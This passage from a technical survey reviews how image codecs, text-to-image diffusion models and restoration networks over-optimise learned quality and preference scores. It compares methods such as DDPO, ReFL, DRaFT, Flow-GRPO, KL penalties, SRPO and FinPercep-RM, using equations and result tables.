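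This is the main reason to doubt that every weakness in a metric will show up in training. Kuznetsov and colleagues also question whether such metrics should be called broken. They argue that any fitted model is valid only within limits, and that a metric may simply be unsuited to images that no natural process would produce.

Two of the results above make that defence less reassuring for anyone who trains on a metric. In the benchmark, one fixed pattern, optimised in advance and added to every image, raised the scores of 13 of the 15 metrics. A network can learn a fixed pattern much more easily than a separate perturbation for each photograph. The codec decoders learned repeating lines and checkerboards during ordinary fine-tuning. Tuning only the last block of the Cheng2020 decoder, which has only about 10,000 parameters, was enough to do serious damage.

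The encoder results show how much it can help to limit what the generator can produce. Tuning the encoder changes only the code, which the unchanged decoder then turns into a picture. Encoder tuning lowered PSNR by 1.7 to 3.3 dB, while decoder tuning lowered it by 11 to 22 dB. On Mbt2018, encoder tuning even reached a slightly higher score than decoder tuning. The fixed decoder probably kept the images closer to what it had learned to produce, and so prevented most of the lines and checkerboards.

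The perturbation experiments cap the size of the change, which is why many of the altered images still look normal. A training loss made of the score alone has no such cap, so a pattern that starts out invisible can grow as long as the score keeps rising. The MSE term in the mixed loss limits this growth because its penalty increases with the square of the change.

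## Text-to-image models trained against preference scores

A text-to-image model has no original to compare its pictures with, so developers cannot restrain training with the kind of pixel-error term that Fingscheidt and colleagues used for their codecs. Instead, they usually penalise the model for moving away from what it generated before fine-tuning. How well this works depends on the training method, the strength of the penalty and the preference score.

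### Policy gradients

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a series of decisions. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), repeats three steps:

1. The model generates images for a batch of prompts, and the program records every partly denoised image along the way.
2. The program computes the score of each finished image.
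3. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the denoising steps that led to high scores become more probable.

The third step is possible because each denoising step is a random draw from a normal distribution whose centre the model predicts. The program can therefore calculate how probable each step was. Write $c$ for the prompt, $x_t$ for the image with $t$ steps to go, $\theta$ for the parameters and $r$ for the score. The direction of improvement is

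$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

This formula uses only the score's value, so the score doesn't have to be differentiable. For example, Black and colleagues trained models to make images that compress to small JPEG files.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. The usual sampler for flow-matching models is random only in its starting noise, so there are no random steps to reinforce. Liu and colleagues add noise at each step, with a correction that keeps the distribution of images the same at every stage. They also save time by training on images made in 10 steps, although the finished model uses 40.

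For each prompt, the program generates a group of images and converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Four images with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.6 give the same advantages, so a score difference too small to matter to a viewer can influence training as much as a large one.

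### Gradients through the score

ReFL and DRaFT calculate how the score would change with each parameter of the generator. This works only if the score is differentiable. Preference scores are, because they are neural networks, but file sizes and object counts are not.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced along with ImageReward, denoises to a late step without tracking gradients. It then predicts the finished image in one jump:

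$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\alpha_t}$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of image and noise at that step. The program scores $\hat{x}_0$ and passes the gradient back to the parameters.

DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), backpropagates the gradient through the denoising steps. A variant, DRaFT-K, backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps. According to *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), training needs substantially fewer images when the gradient goes back a single step.

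Direct gradients can expose a score's flaws faster than policy gradients because they carry more information. A policy gradient uses one number per image and can reinforce a flaw only after the model happens to generate it. The score's own gradient gives a direction for every pixel value, so it can point towards a flaw that no image shows yet. The same gradient produces adversarial perturbations. The DRaFT paper includes deliberate "diffusion adversarial examples" for the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse", with "cat" as the target class.

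In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model. Training with direct gradients changed its images noticeably within 30 steps, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, needed more than 100. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, reports that DRaFT, which also uses direct gradients, reached higher scores sooner than reinforcement learning.

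Over-optimisation also depends on which denoising steps are trained. Early steps settle the layout of a picture, and late ones refine its texture and colour. ReFL and DRaFT mostly train the late steps, because backpropagating through many steps is unstable and takes a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues compared training with PickScore on the noisiest quarter of the process, the cleanest quarter and the whole range. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three results and marked the worst one if it looked too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. Training only on the cleanest quarter made these faults much more common.

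Slower optimisation is not necessarily safer. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared methods including DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an aesthetic score as the target. DDPO never scored as high as ReFL or DRaFT, yet its images quickly became similar to one another.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

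For a given prompt, let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates image $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability after fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the new model often makes images that used to be rare. The penalised objective is

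$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is the original distribution, reweighted by the score:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\big]$$

We can check this by solving the formula for $r(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is greatest when $p=p^*$.

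Suppose the original model generates a certain artefact once in 1,000 images, and that the artefact scores 3 points above all other images, which score the same. Its odds are multiplied by $e^{3/\beta}$:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of images with the artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 22,026 | 96% |

A moderate reduction in the penalty thus turns a rare fault into the normal output. Best-of-N selection would need more than 3,000 images per prompt to pick the artefact 96% of the time. The artefact appears in more than half of the images once $\beta$ falls to about 0.43, and one a thousand times rarer would do so at 0.22, so greater rarity gives little protection.

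The example assumes that no good image can match the artefact's score. If the other images' scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the artefact scored 3 points above their average, its share at $\beta=0.3$ would be only about 8%, because the best ordinary images would also gain weight. The penalty therefore helps least when good images have little room to score higher.

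In practice, developers apply the penalty at each denoising step. In Flow-GRPO, the old and new models' steps are normal distributions with the same variance, so the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. Training does not change the distribution of the starting noise, so the formula for $p^*$ only approximates the distribution of finished images.

### What over-optimised images look like

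Kang and colleagues distinguish two results of over-optimisation. In semantic collapse, the images no longer show recognisable content from the prompt. In diversity collapse, the images become too similar to one another.

Semantic collapse is a particular danger with scores that ignore the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor, for example, is a simple formula applied to CLIP's image features and fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated images in its training data were mostly artworks. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, so a model trained against it can stop depicting the requested subject without lowering its score.

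Kang and colleagues trained several methods on this predictor while limiting how often each could consult it. Two methods reached almost the same aesthetic score, but with very different images:

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 |

SEIKO is an earlier method that uses direct gradients, and SQDF is the researchers' own method. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between pairs of images, so a higher value means the images are more varied. Both methods penalised KL divergence, which makes the gap between them more striking. The evidence for lost prompt content comes from ImageReward and other scores, not from human raters.

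Diversity can collapse even when the preference score is accurate. The score rates each image separately, so it doesn't reward variety. Without a penalty, a model maximises its score by generating only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, however good the alternatives are.

Training against preference scores also changes individual images. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. Earlier researchers also found that these scores reward smooth images with little detail. In Shen and colleagues' examples, DanceGRPO, a GRPO method, produced excessive gloss and bright outlines along edges.

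### Scores and held-out judges during training

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, fine-tuned a model on CLIP score, which measures how well the image matches the text, and also tracked HPS, ICT and HP. HPS and HP measure preference, while ICT mainly measures agreement with the text. ICT and HP are newer scores by some of the same researchers. The table shows the change from the original model.

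| Training step | CLIP (trained) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

By step 200, CLIP had made almost half of its total gain with hardly any loss in the preference scores. In the last 100 steps, CLIP gained only 0.71 points while HP lost 3.38. ICT kept rising, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen no problem. These percentages show where the scores diverged, but they don't measure how much worse the images looked, because they compare scores with different scales and are not human ratings.

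Shen and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX on HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2, with several methods and collected human ratings. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in rating images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The last two columns show the percentage of "excellent" ratings. Direct-Align and SRPO are the researchers' own methods.

| Model | HPS (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval | Realism | Overall |
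|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, before training | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

All four methods that raised HPS received fewer excellent ratings overall than the original model. They also raised PickScore and ImageReward, which were not used in training, so checking these held-out preference scores would not have revealed the decline. But GenEval, the object-detector test, fell for all four.

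The drop for DRaFT-LV, a shortened form of DRaFT, is small enough to be due to chance. The drop for ReFL is more convincing, although the researchers wrote their own implementations of both methods. The share of excellent ratings also does not reflect changes among the three lower grades, so it is not quite the average quality used to define over-optimisation. The table only compares models before and after training, so it does not show when quality began to fall.

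### Two scores fitted to the same preferences

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked two preference scores during training. They built a preference score from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by adding a small amount of noise to an image, passing it through the generator with its prompt, and training a small network to predict human preferences from the generator's internal features. In the main version, they also adjusted the generator's parameters.

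DiT-Reward used the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3 but, unlike HPSv3, did not start from a vision-language model. The two scores predicted people's choices about equally well. On HPDv3, the most recent of four test sets, DiT-Reward was right 77.6% of the time and HPSv3 76.9%.

The researchers then used Flow-GRPO to train one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on each score, with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.01$. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated images for 2,048 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the overall ratings, averaged over the 18 checkpoints from step 60 to step 1,080.

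| Judge | Before training | Trained on HPSv3 | Trained on DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

When a model was trained against DiT-Reward, its DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley-Terry formula used to train DiT-Reward, that 6-point gain implies a 99.8% chance that an image from the trained model would beat one from before training. But averaged across checkpoints, GPT-5's ratings rose by only 0.12 points and Gemini's by 0.49. The DiT-Reward score kept rising after both judges' ratings had peaked.

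Artefacts appeared at a similar stage in both runs, and Yang and colleagues mark step 1,020 as a common reference point. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, false details accumulated, and the images converged on a few styles and began to omit parts of the prompt.

Training on HPSv3 increased saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and shapes. Training on DiT-Reward preserved the overall structure better but could produce muted colours and stray faces. Images from the model trained on DiT-Reward were rated higher for realism and detail, while the model trained on HPSv3 followed prompts slightly better late in training.

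The scoring network has to extrapolate beyond the preference pairs, and its earlier training influences how it does so. Neither the preference data nor the accuracy on test pairs therefore determines how a score will fail. Yang and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned more about visual structure and the VLM more about following text. The evidence comes from one generator and two AI judges, and the researchers identified the artefacts by eye, so it does not show when people would have noticed the decline.

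### KL penalties and early stopping

Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With a suitable penalty, GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95% and text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%, while four automatic measures of image quality stayed roughly stable. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, those measures did not fall, but the images lost their variety.

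In one study, a KL penalty was not equivalent to early stopping. With the right strength, it let the model reach the same high reward as training without a penalty while preserving image quality, though training took longer. This fits the theory, because the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $p^*$, has the highest expected score possible at its KL divergence from the original model, whereas a model stopped early may score lower at the same divergence. But if producing an artefact is the way to raise the score with the least divergence, $p^*$ will produce it too.

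The DiT-Reward runs and SEIKO's result show that a penalty also does not guarantee safety in practice. The penalty's strength is hard to compare between methods, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group before weighing them against the penalty.

The method used to optimise the penalised objective also matters. Kang and colleagues varied the penalty in DDPO, DRaFT and SQDF. At a given aesthetic score, SQDF's images mostly matched their prompts better and were more diverse than those from the other two methods. SQDF sends the gradient back through only one denoising step and makes the score more reliable by using a consistency model, a network that predicts the finished image in one step.

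SQDF gives less weight to the early, noisy steps. Removing this adjustment raised the aesthetic score but made alignment and diversity much worse. Shen and colleagues concluded almost the opposite, that late steps need less weight. Their Direct-Align method may explain the difference. It adds known noise to a finished image, lets the model remove only a small part of that noise, then subtracts the rest exactly. This gives an accurate image to score even at noisy steps, where SQDF had to rely on a prediction.

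Early stopping is simpler, but it needs a signal that quality has peaked. In the CLIP experiment, anyone watching the preference scores could have found a good stopping point around step 200. On FLUX, PickScore and ImageReward would not have provided that signal. Ba and colleagues also object that stopping early does not remove the cause of the problem.

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) looks for a cause of over-optimisation in the training process. Its method, TDPO-R, uses the order of the denoising steps and counters primacy bias, a network's tendency to overfit its earliest experience. The paper links this bias to the active neurons of the network that assesses intermediate steps, and reports that TDPO-R reduces over-optimisation.

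### Several scores at once

Combining scores can help if they have different flaws, because an image that exploits one score may lose points on another. Shen and colleagues doubt that this removes the flaws. For example, training against CLIPScore tends to darken images, and training against HPSv2.1 tends to oversaturate them. Adding the two scores can balance these effects without guiding training towards a better image.

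Ba and colleagues argue that the usual methods also ignore differences between prompts. A good image of one subject may score 0.9, while no good image of another can score above 0.7. They blame a loss that subtracts the combined score from the same constant for every prompt. As written, the constant doesn't affect training because its gradient is zero. The more serious problem is that the loss keeps pushing every score up, even when it is already as high as a good image for that prompt can get.

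One remedy generates several images for each prompt in advance and uses those on the Pareto frontier as the target. An image is on the frontier if no other image is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Training then moves the other images' scores towards the frontier, which consists of scores the generator has already achieved for that prompt.

Scores are classed as strong or weak by how well they predict human choices. CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. During training, a vision-language model (VLM) checks for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program removes the weak score responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The last stage uses only the strong scores, and the program updates the targets as better images appear.

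With this method, 48.0% of images improved on both of two scores, but only 17.1% improved on all four. The reported win rate in human evaluations was nearly 80%, so people saw a clear benefit even though few images improved on every measure. The distinction between weak and strong scores is less certain as a general rule, because DiT-Reward and HPSv3 were almost equally accurate but led to different results.

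### Relative scores

SRPO (semantic relative preference optimisation), from Shen and colleagues, applies one score twice to the same image. The first time, the program adds a phrase for a desired quality to the prompt, such as "Realistic photo". The second time, it adds a phrase for an unwanted one, such as "CG Render". The reward is the difference. For a CLIP-type score with image features $f(x)$ and text features $C_1$ and $C_2$, this is

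$$r(x)=f(x)^{\top}C_1-f(x)^{\top}C_2=f(x)^{\top}(C_1-C_2)$$

If extra gloss raises both scores by 0.03, their difference stays the same, so training does not reward the gloss. A bias that raises one score more than the other still changes the difference.

The human ratings support the idea. SRPO raised the share of images with excellent realism from 8.2% to 38.9%, while HPS stayed at 0.289. Direct-Align with the ordinary score did worse than the original model, so the relative score probably accounts for most of the gain. The raters judged realism, which is also the quality that the added phrase specifies.

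SRPO works less well when the scoring network was trained on few examples of the phrase. Training for a "Cyberpunk" style produced grid-like artefacts, and raters mostly found the images comparable to the original model's. This suggests that a relative score can remove some shared biases while leaving weaknesses specific to the phrase.

### Constraining the starting noise

Some methods leave the generator unchanged and adjust only the random noise it starts from. A one-step generator suits this approach because the gradient of the finished image's score can be passed straight back to the noise. But optimisation can make the noise unlike anything the generator was trained on, which causes artefacts in the image.

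Earlier methods penalised noise with unusual statistics. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) instead constrains how the noise is updated, but not the adjusted noise itself. White noise has no dominant frequency, so the method splits the gradient into its frequencies, groups these into blocks of 16, and makes each block's magnitude match the value expected for white noise.

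On FLUX, the method reached a similar aesthetic score in 30% of the time taken by MPGR, the best earlier penalty-based method. The constraint took 0.04% of the running time. Other preference scores held up, which Hwang and Sung take as evidence against reward hacking. This is encouraging, but given Shen and colleagues' result, it does not establish that people would like the images as much.

### Conditioning on quality

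A generator can also learn what high-scoring images look like without following the score's gradient. In *IQA-Adapter*, Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues (2025) first tried gradient guidance with no-reference metrics on SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model. Scores on the target metric rose, but scores on other metrics generally did not, probably because the guidance exploited weaknesses in the target metric.

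Their alternative, IQA-Adapter, adds a small trainable module to the generator. During training, the generator learns to remove noise from existing images while the module receives their quality scores. At generation time, the user requests a high score, such as one in the top 1% of the training images. Because training uses only the scores of existing images, the generator has little opportunity to learn artificial patterns that inflate the score. It can still learn the metric's errors on those images.

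Adapters trained on a single metric improved the average over many metrics by 7 to 9%, and the training metric did not gain much more than the others. The adapter chosen for human testing combined TOPIQ, a no-reference metric, with the LAION aesthetic predictor. In a study with 1,017 users and more than 22,300 responses, its high-quality setting won 60% of comparisons with the original SDXL and lost 32%.

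Part of that gain may come from the last stage of training, which used about 170,000 images with high aesthetic scores. But the quality setting had its own effect, as people preferred high to medium and medium to low.

The adapter had little effect on how well images matched their prompts, scoring 55.3% on GenEval compared with 56.3% for SDXL. Some adapters were worse at counting, apparently because they added small details that sometimes included extra objects. Setting the adapter's strength too high could also make the images look over-stylised.

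## Restoration models trained against no-reference scores

Restoration researchers usually have an original for each training image, so they can compare outputs with it. Some still train on no-reference scores, because the original is only one of many images that fit the degraded input, and it may not be a very good one. In *Beyond Ground-Truth*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored the photographs in several training collections with no-reference metrics. Most collections averaged between 5 and 8, where a high-quality image would score close to 9. They argue that a network trained to match such originals learns to produce their average quality. These scores come from the kind of metric they then optimise, but human raters also preferred 42.5% of the enhanced images in DiffIQA to the originals. Photographs taken in real rain, snow or haze usually have no clean original.

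### What ties the output to the input

A no-reference score depends only on the output. A network that ignored its input and returned the same sharp landscape every time could therefore score very well. Researchers prevent this by keeping a second loss that measures the distance $d$ from the original $x$. For a degraded image $y$, a network $f$ and a score $Q$ with weight $\lambda$, the total is

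$$\mathcal{L}=d\big(f(y),x\big)-\lambda\,Q\big(f(y)\big)$$

The distance term limits the damage but does not prevent it. Suppose a pixel already matches the original, and brightening it by $\delta$ raises the score by $g\delta$. If $d$ is squared error, the loss changes by $\delta^2-\lambda g\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta=\lambda g/2$. Minimising the loss therefore moves the pixel away from its correct value whenever $g$ is not zero.

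### Fine-tuning on MUSIQ

In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) first looked for a suitable score by testing 42 versions of 20 no-reference metrics against people's choices between super-resolved images. They then tested the best seven on a larger set. MUSIQ did best in the final test, matching 82.7% of the choices.

A second dataset contains 20,193 image patches, each with four enhanced versions that people labelled better than, similar to or worse than the original. Only 1,270 of these groups of four include a version labelled worse. In 95% of those groups, MUSIQ ranked at least one version labelled worse above one labelled similar, and its rank correlation with the labels averaged only 0.17. MUSIQ was thus good at choosing between two models' outputs but poor at recognising images that enhancement had made worse,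 which is the kind of image that optimisation tends to produce.

Zhang and colleagues expect this to matter little. Only about 6% of the training groups contain a worse version, and MUSIQ gives a worse version the highest score in about 34% of those, so always training on the top-scoring version would use a worse one about 2% of the time. That reasoning works for choosing among existing images, but direct optimisation can create faulty images that the dataset does not contain.

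When researchers fine-tuned a super-resolution network on MUSIQ without further restrictions, stripes appeared in clear sky and alternating blue and red pixels appeared on a dark rock. The researchers compare these patterns to adversarial perturbations.

Their remedy was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's existing parameters $W$ unchanged and trains only a correction made from two thin matrices:

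$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a correction of rank 48, the rank used for SwinIR, holds only 96,000. Training these corrections took 20,000 steps and used pixel error, a perceptual distance from the target image, and the MUSIQ score with a weight of 0.05. Most of the patterns disappeared in the published examples. These examples are the only evidence for LoRA itself, with no human ratings or scores for the unrestricted version.

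Having few trainable parameters is probably not the whole explanation, because tuning a final block with only about 10,000 parameters did serious damage in the codec experiments. LoRA changed only inner layers of the super-resolution networks and left the last layers, which produce the pixels, unchanged. That may have mattered as much as the low rank.

### Choosing targets or optimising directly

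A score can also influence training without entering the loss, by deciding which version of a photograph the network should imitate. One option is to draw the target at random, with higher-scoring versions more likely:

$$P(I_k)=\frac{e^{Q(I_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q(I_j)/\tau}}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 10. In one of their examples, people had labelled two enhanced versions better than the original, but MUSIQ scored them 36.13 and 54.19. With this setting, the formula picks the higher-scoring version about six times as often. Another option is to cut the same small patch from every version and train on the highest-scoring patch.

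The table shows results for SwinIR on 100 test images. Q-Align is a no-reference score computed with a vision-language model, and it was not used in training. The last row averages the best score among the available versions of each test image.

| Training | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | MUSIQ | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 22.72 | 0.227 | 59.47 | 3.17 |
| Any version, at random | 22.45 | 0.180 | 65.27 | 3.52 |
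| Versions people labelled better | 22.30 | 0.169 | 66.39 | 3.56 |
| The same, weighted by MUSIQ | 22.29 | 0.171 | 66.83 | 3.62 |
| All versions, weighted by MUSIQ | 22.27 | 0.171 | 66.73 | 3.60 |
| Patch with the highest MUSIQ | 22.08 | 0.167 | 68.08 | 3.67 |
| Versions people labelled better, then direct optimisation | 22.01 | 0.169 | 69.70 | 3.70 |
| Patch with the highest MUSIQ, then direct optimisation | 21.77 | 0.174 | 70.81 | 3.75 |
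| Best available version | – | – | 69.64 | 3.78 |

About half of the rise in MUSIQ came from adding enhanced versions at random. Once the targets were weighted by MUSIQ, the human labels made almost no difference to these scores.

Compared with training on the versions people labelled better, choosing the best patch raised MUSIQ, the trained score, by 1.69 points, and direct optimisation raised it by 3.31. On Q-Align, which was held out, the gains were 0.11 and 0.14. Direct optimisation therefore roughly doubled the MUSIQ gain but increased the Q-Align gain much less. With Real-ESRGAN, direct optimisation produced 3.5 times the MUSIQ gain of choosing the best patch and 2.4 times the Q-Align gain.

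Together, the two methods raised the MUSIQ score above that of the best available versions, while the Q-Align score stayed slightly below theirs. This could be a sign of mild over-optimisation, but two other held-out scores, NIMA and TOPIQ, also ended slightly above those of the best versions.

Giving more weight to the perceptual distance reversed part of the effect. For Real-ESRGAN trained on the versions people labelled better, MUSIQ fell from 72.69 to 70.28, LPIPS improved from 0.235 to 0.226, and Q-Align changed little. Keeping the adversarial loss during fine-tuning also made little difference. When the researchers dropped MUSIQ and strengthened the adversarial loss instead, Q-Align did not improve. They attribute this to the discriminator learning the current faults of one generator rather than what people like in general.

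Likeness fell more on photographs taken with two cameras, where the combined method raised Real-ESRGAN's MUSIQ score from 52.74 to 65.12 but worsened its LPIPS score from 0.28 to 0.32.

Twelve volunteers then compared SwinIR trained with the combined method against SwinIR trained on the versions people had labelled better. Each saw 25 pairs and moved a slider to switch between the two results. On average, they preferred the combined method 69.7% of the time (95% interval 60.2 to 79.1%). This is good evidence that people liked its images more, but the networks differed in both their training targets and the use of direct optimisation, so the study cannot separate the two effects. The volunteers' preferences also do not show whether the added detail was correct. Zhang and colleagues show examples with mangled letters and lines running in the wrong direction, and suggest that blurred text may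 be better than wrong text.

### CLIP-IQA as a reward

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, report a clearer failure. In December 2025 they described fine-tuning three diffusion models for super-resolution with ReFL, using CLIP-IQA as the reward. These are the figures for one of the models, DiT4SR, on a test set called RealSR:

| Metric | Before | CLIP-IQA as reward | FinPercep-RM as reward |
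|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| MUSIQ | 68.073 | 66.789 | 70.891 |
| MANIQA | 0.661 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| LIQE | 3.977 | 3.856 | 4.289 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.302 |

With CLIP-IQA as the reward, only CLIP-IQA improved. The other no-reference scores fell for all three models on all four test sets, and LPIPS worsened wherever there was an original. The published examples have local artefacts and a painted look. Held-out scores were a useful warning here, unlike in the FLUX experiment, where PickScore and ImageReward rose as people's ratings fell.

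But the figures need an independent check. In 19 of the 24 MUSIQ averages for fine-tuned models, the three digits after the decimal point are consecutive, such as 789 or 456. Fewer than 1 in 100 averages would show this pattern by chance, and none of the 12 averages for the original models does. Liu and colleagues do not comment on the pattern.

They blame the failure on a score that judges the image as a whole and barely changes when a small area goes wrong. Their replacement, FinPercep-RM, adds a second network to CLIP-IQA that draws a map of where the defects are. The map then modifies CLIP-IQA's deepest features $f_N$ before a small network computes the score:

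$$S=\mathrm{MLP}(f_N\odot M)$$

Here $M$ is between 0 and 1 at each position, with higher values for worse defects. Taken literally, this formula gives the same score to every image whose $M$ is zero everywhere, so sharpening a clean image further would not raise its score. Another part of the training loss counteracts this by pulling the scores of original images towards their CLIP-IQA scores, which vary from image to image.

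To train the map, the researchers made 30,000 images with known defects. They degraded good photographs, restored them with diffusion models and pasted parts of the results back into the originals. Some of the pasted areas were random shapes and others followed the outlines of objects. For an original $x$ and a mixed image $x'$, the target map combines the pixel difference with the difference between features $\phi$ from DINOv3, a recognition network:

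$$M_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{normalise}\Big(\alpha\,|x'-x|+(1-\alpha)\big(1-\cos(\phi(x'),\phi(x))\big)\Big)$$

The reward also learns to score the original above the mixed image, and the mixed image above the full restoration. This teaches it to find local damage, but also to treat every change from the original as damage, including improvements.

Using the complete reward from the start made training unstable, so the researchers begin with plain CLIP-IQA, add the map network, and enlarge it in stages, training the super-resolution model on each version in turn. On another test set, DiT4SR scored 71.83 on MUSIQ before fine-tuning, 71.98 after training without the stages, and 73.46 after training with them.

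In a user study, people preferred DiT4SR trained with FinPercep-RM to the original DiT4SR in 78.9% of comparisons for realism and 76.8% for fidelity. The trained model also beat three other methods on both questions, with 72.6 to 85.3% of the votes. The main text does not give the number of raters. The study did not include the model trained on CLIP-IQA, so only other metrics and example images support the claim that FinPercep-RM fixes CLIP-IQA's failure as a reward.

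### Two ways for faces to go wrong

*DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of failure in face restoration. In the more severe form, all the faces take on the same, almost painted style, with sharp but exaggerated features. In the less severe form, the same blemishes and skin patterns, such as acne marks, appear on many faces, or the skin is so smooth that the face looks uncanny.

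The reward model is HPSv2 retrained on 117,540 pairs of face images. Half of the pairs compare an original with a restoration, and the original is always labelled as better. People labelled only 3,600 pairs. For most of the others, a classifier predicted the human choice from six existing metrics, including PSNR, LPIPS and MUSIQ. The retrained model matched people's choices on 87.8% of 360 pairs, compared with 63.1% for HPSv2.

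That accuracy did not extend to other kinds of images. On a standard test set, the degraded inputs had an average reward of 0.340, higher than the averages for the outputs of all eight existing restoration methods (0.074 to 0.337). The training pairs contained only originals and restorations, and the reward apparently extrapolated badly to degraded images.

The main remedy is to keep training the reward model. After every 10 training steps of the restoration model, the program makes new restorations and trains the reward model on them with the same pairwise loss as ImageReward, always labelling the original as the winner. A restoration that exploits a flaw in the reward model becomes a losing example, much as it would for a GAN's discriminator. But the reward model never learns that a restoration can be better than its original, which was one reason for using no-reference scores.

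Wu and colleagues also include two fidelity terms in the training objective. One is LPIPS. The other uses a wavelet transform to separate coarse content from fine detail, then compares only the coarse content of the two images. In the simplest such transform, alternating one-pixel stripes of brightness 78 and 178 have the same coarse content as flat grey at 128, so this term does not penalise the model for adding fine texture. A further penalty keeps the model's parameters close to their starting values.

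The researchers tested these parts on DiffBIR, a diffusion model for restoration. Landmark error measures how far features such as the eyes and mouth are from their positions in the original.

| Training | Landmark error | MUSIQ | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.27 | 74.46 | 5.79 |
| Fidelity terms and parameter penalty | 1.96 | 54.70 | 5.66 |
| The same, with a fixed reward | 1.88 | 71.12 | 5.61 |
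| The same, with an updated reward | 1.86 | 74.82 | 5.85 |

The fidelity terms made the faces more accurate but too smooth. Adding the fixed reward restored detail, but the acne-like marks appeared despite the fidelity terms and the penalty. Fidelity terms can therefore preserve the shape of a face without preventing false detail on its skin. Updating the reward removed the marks in the published example.

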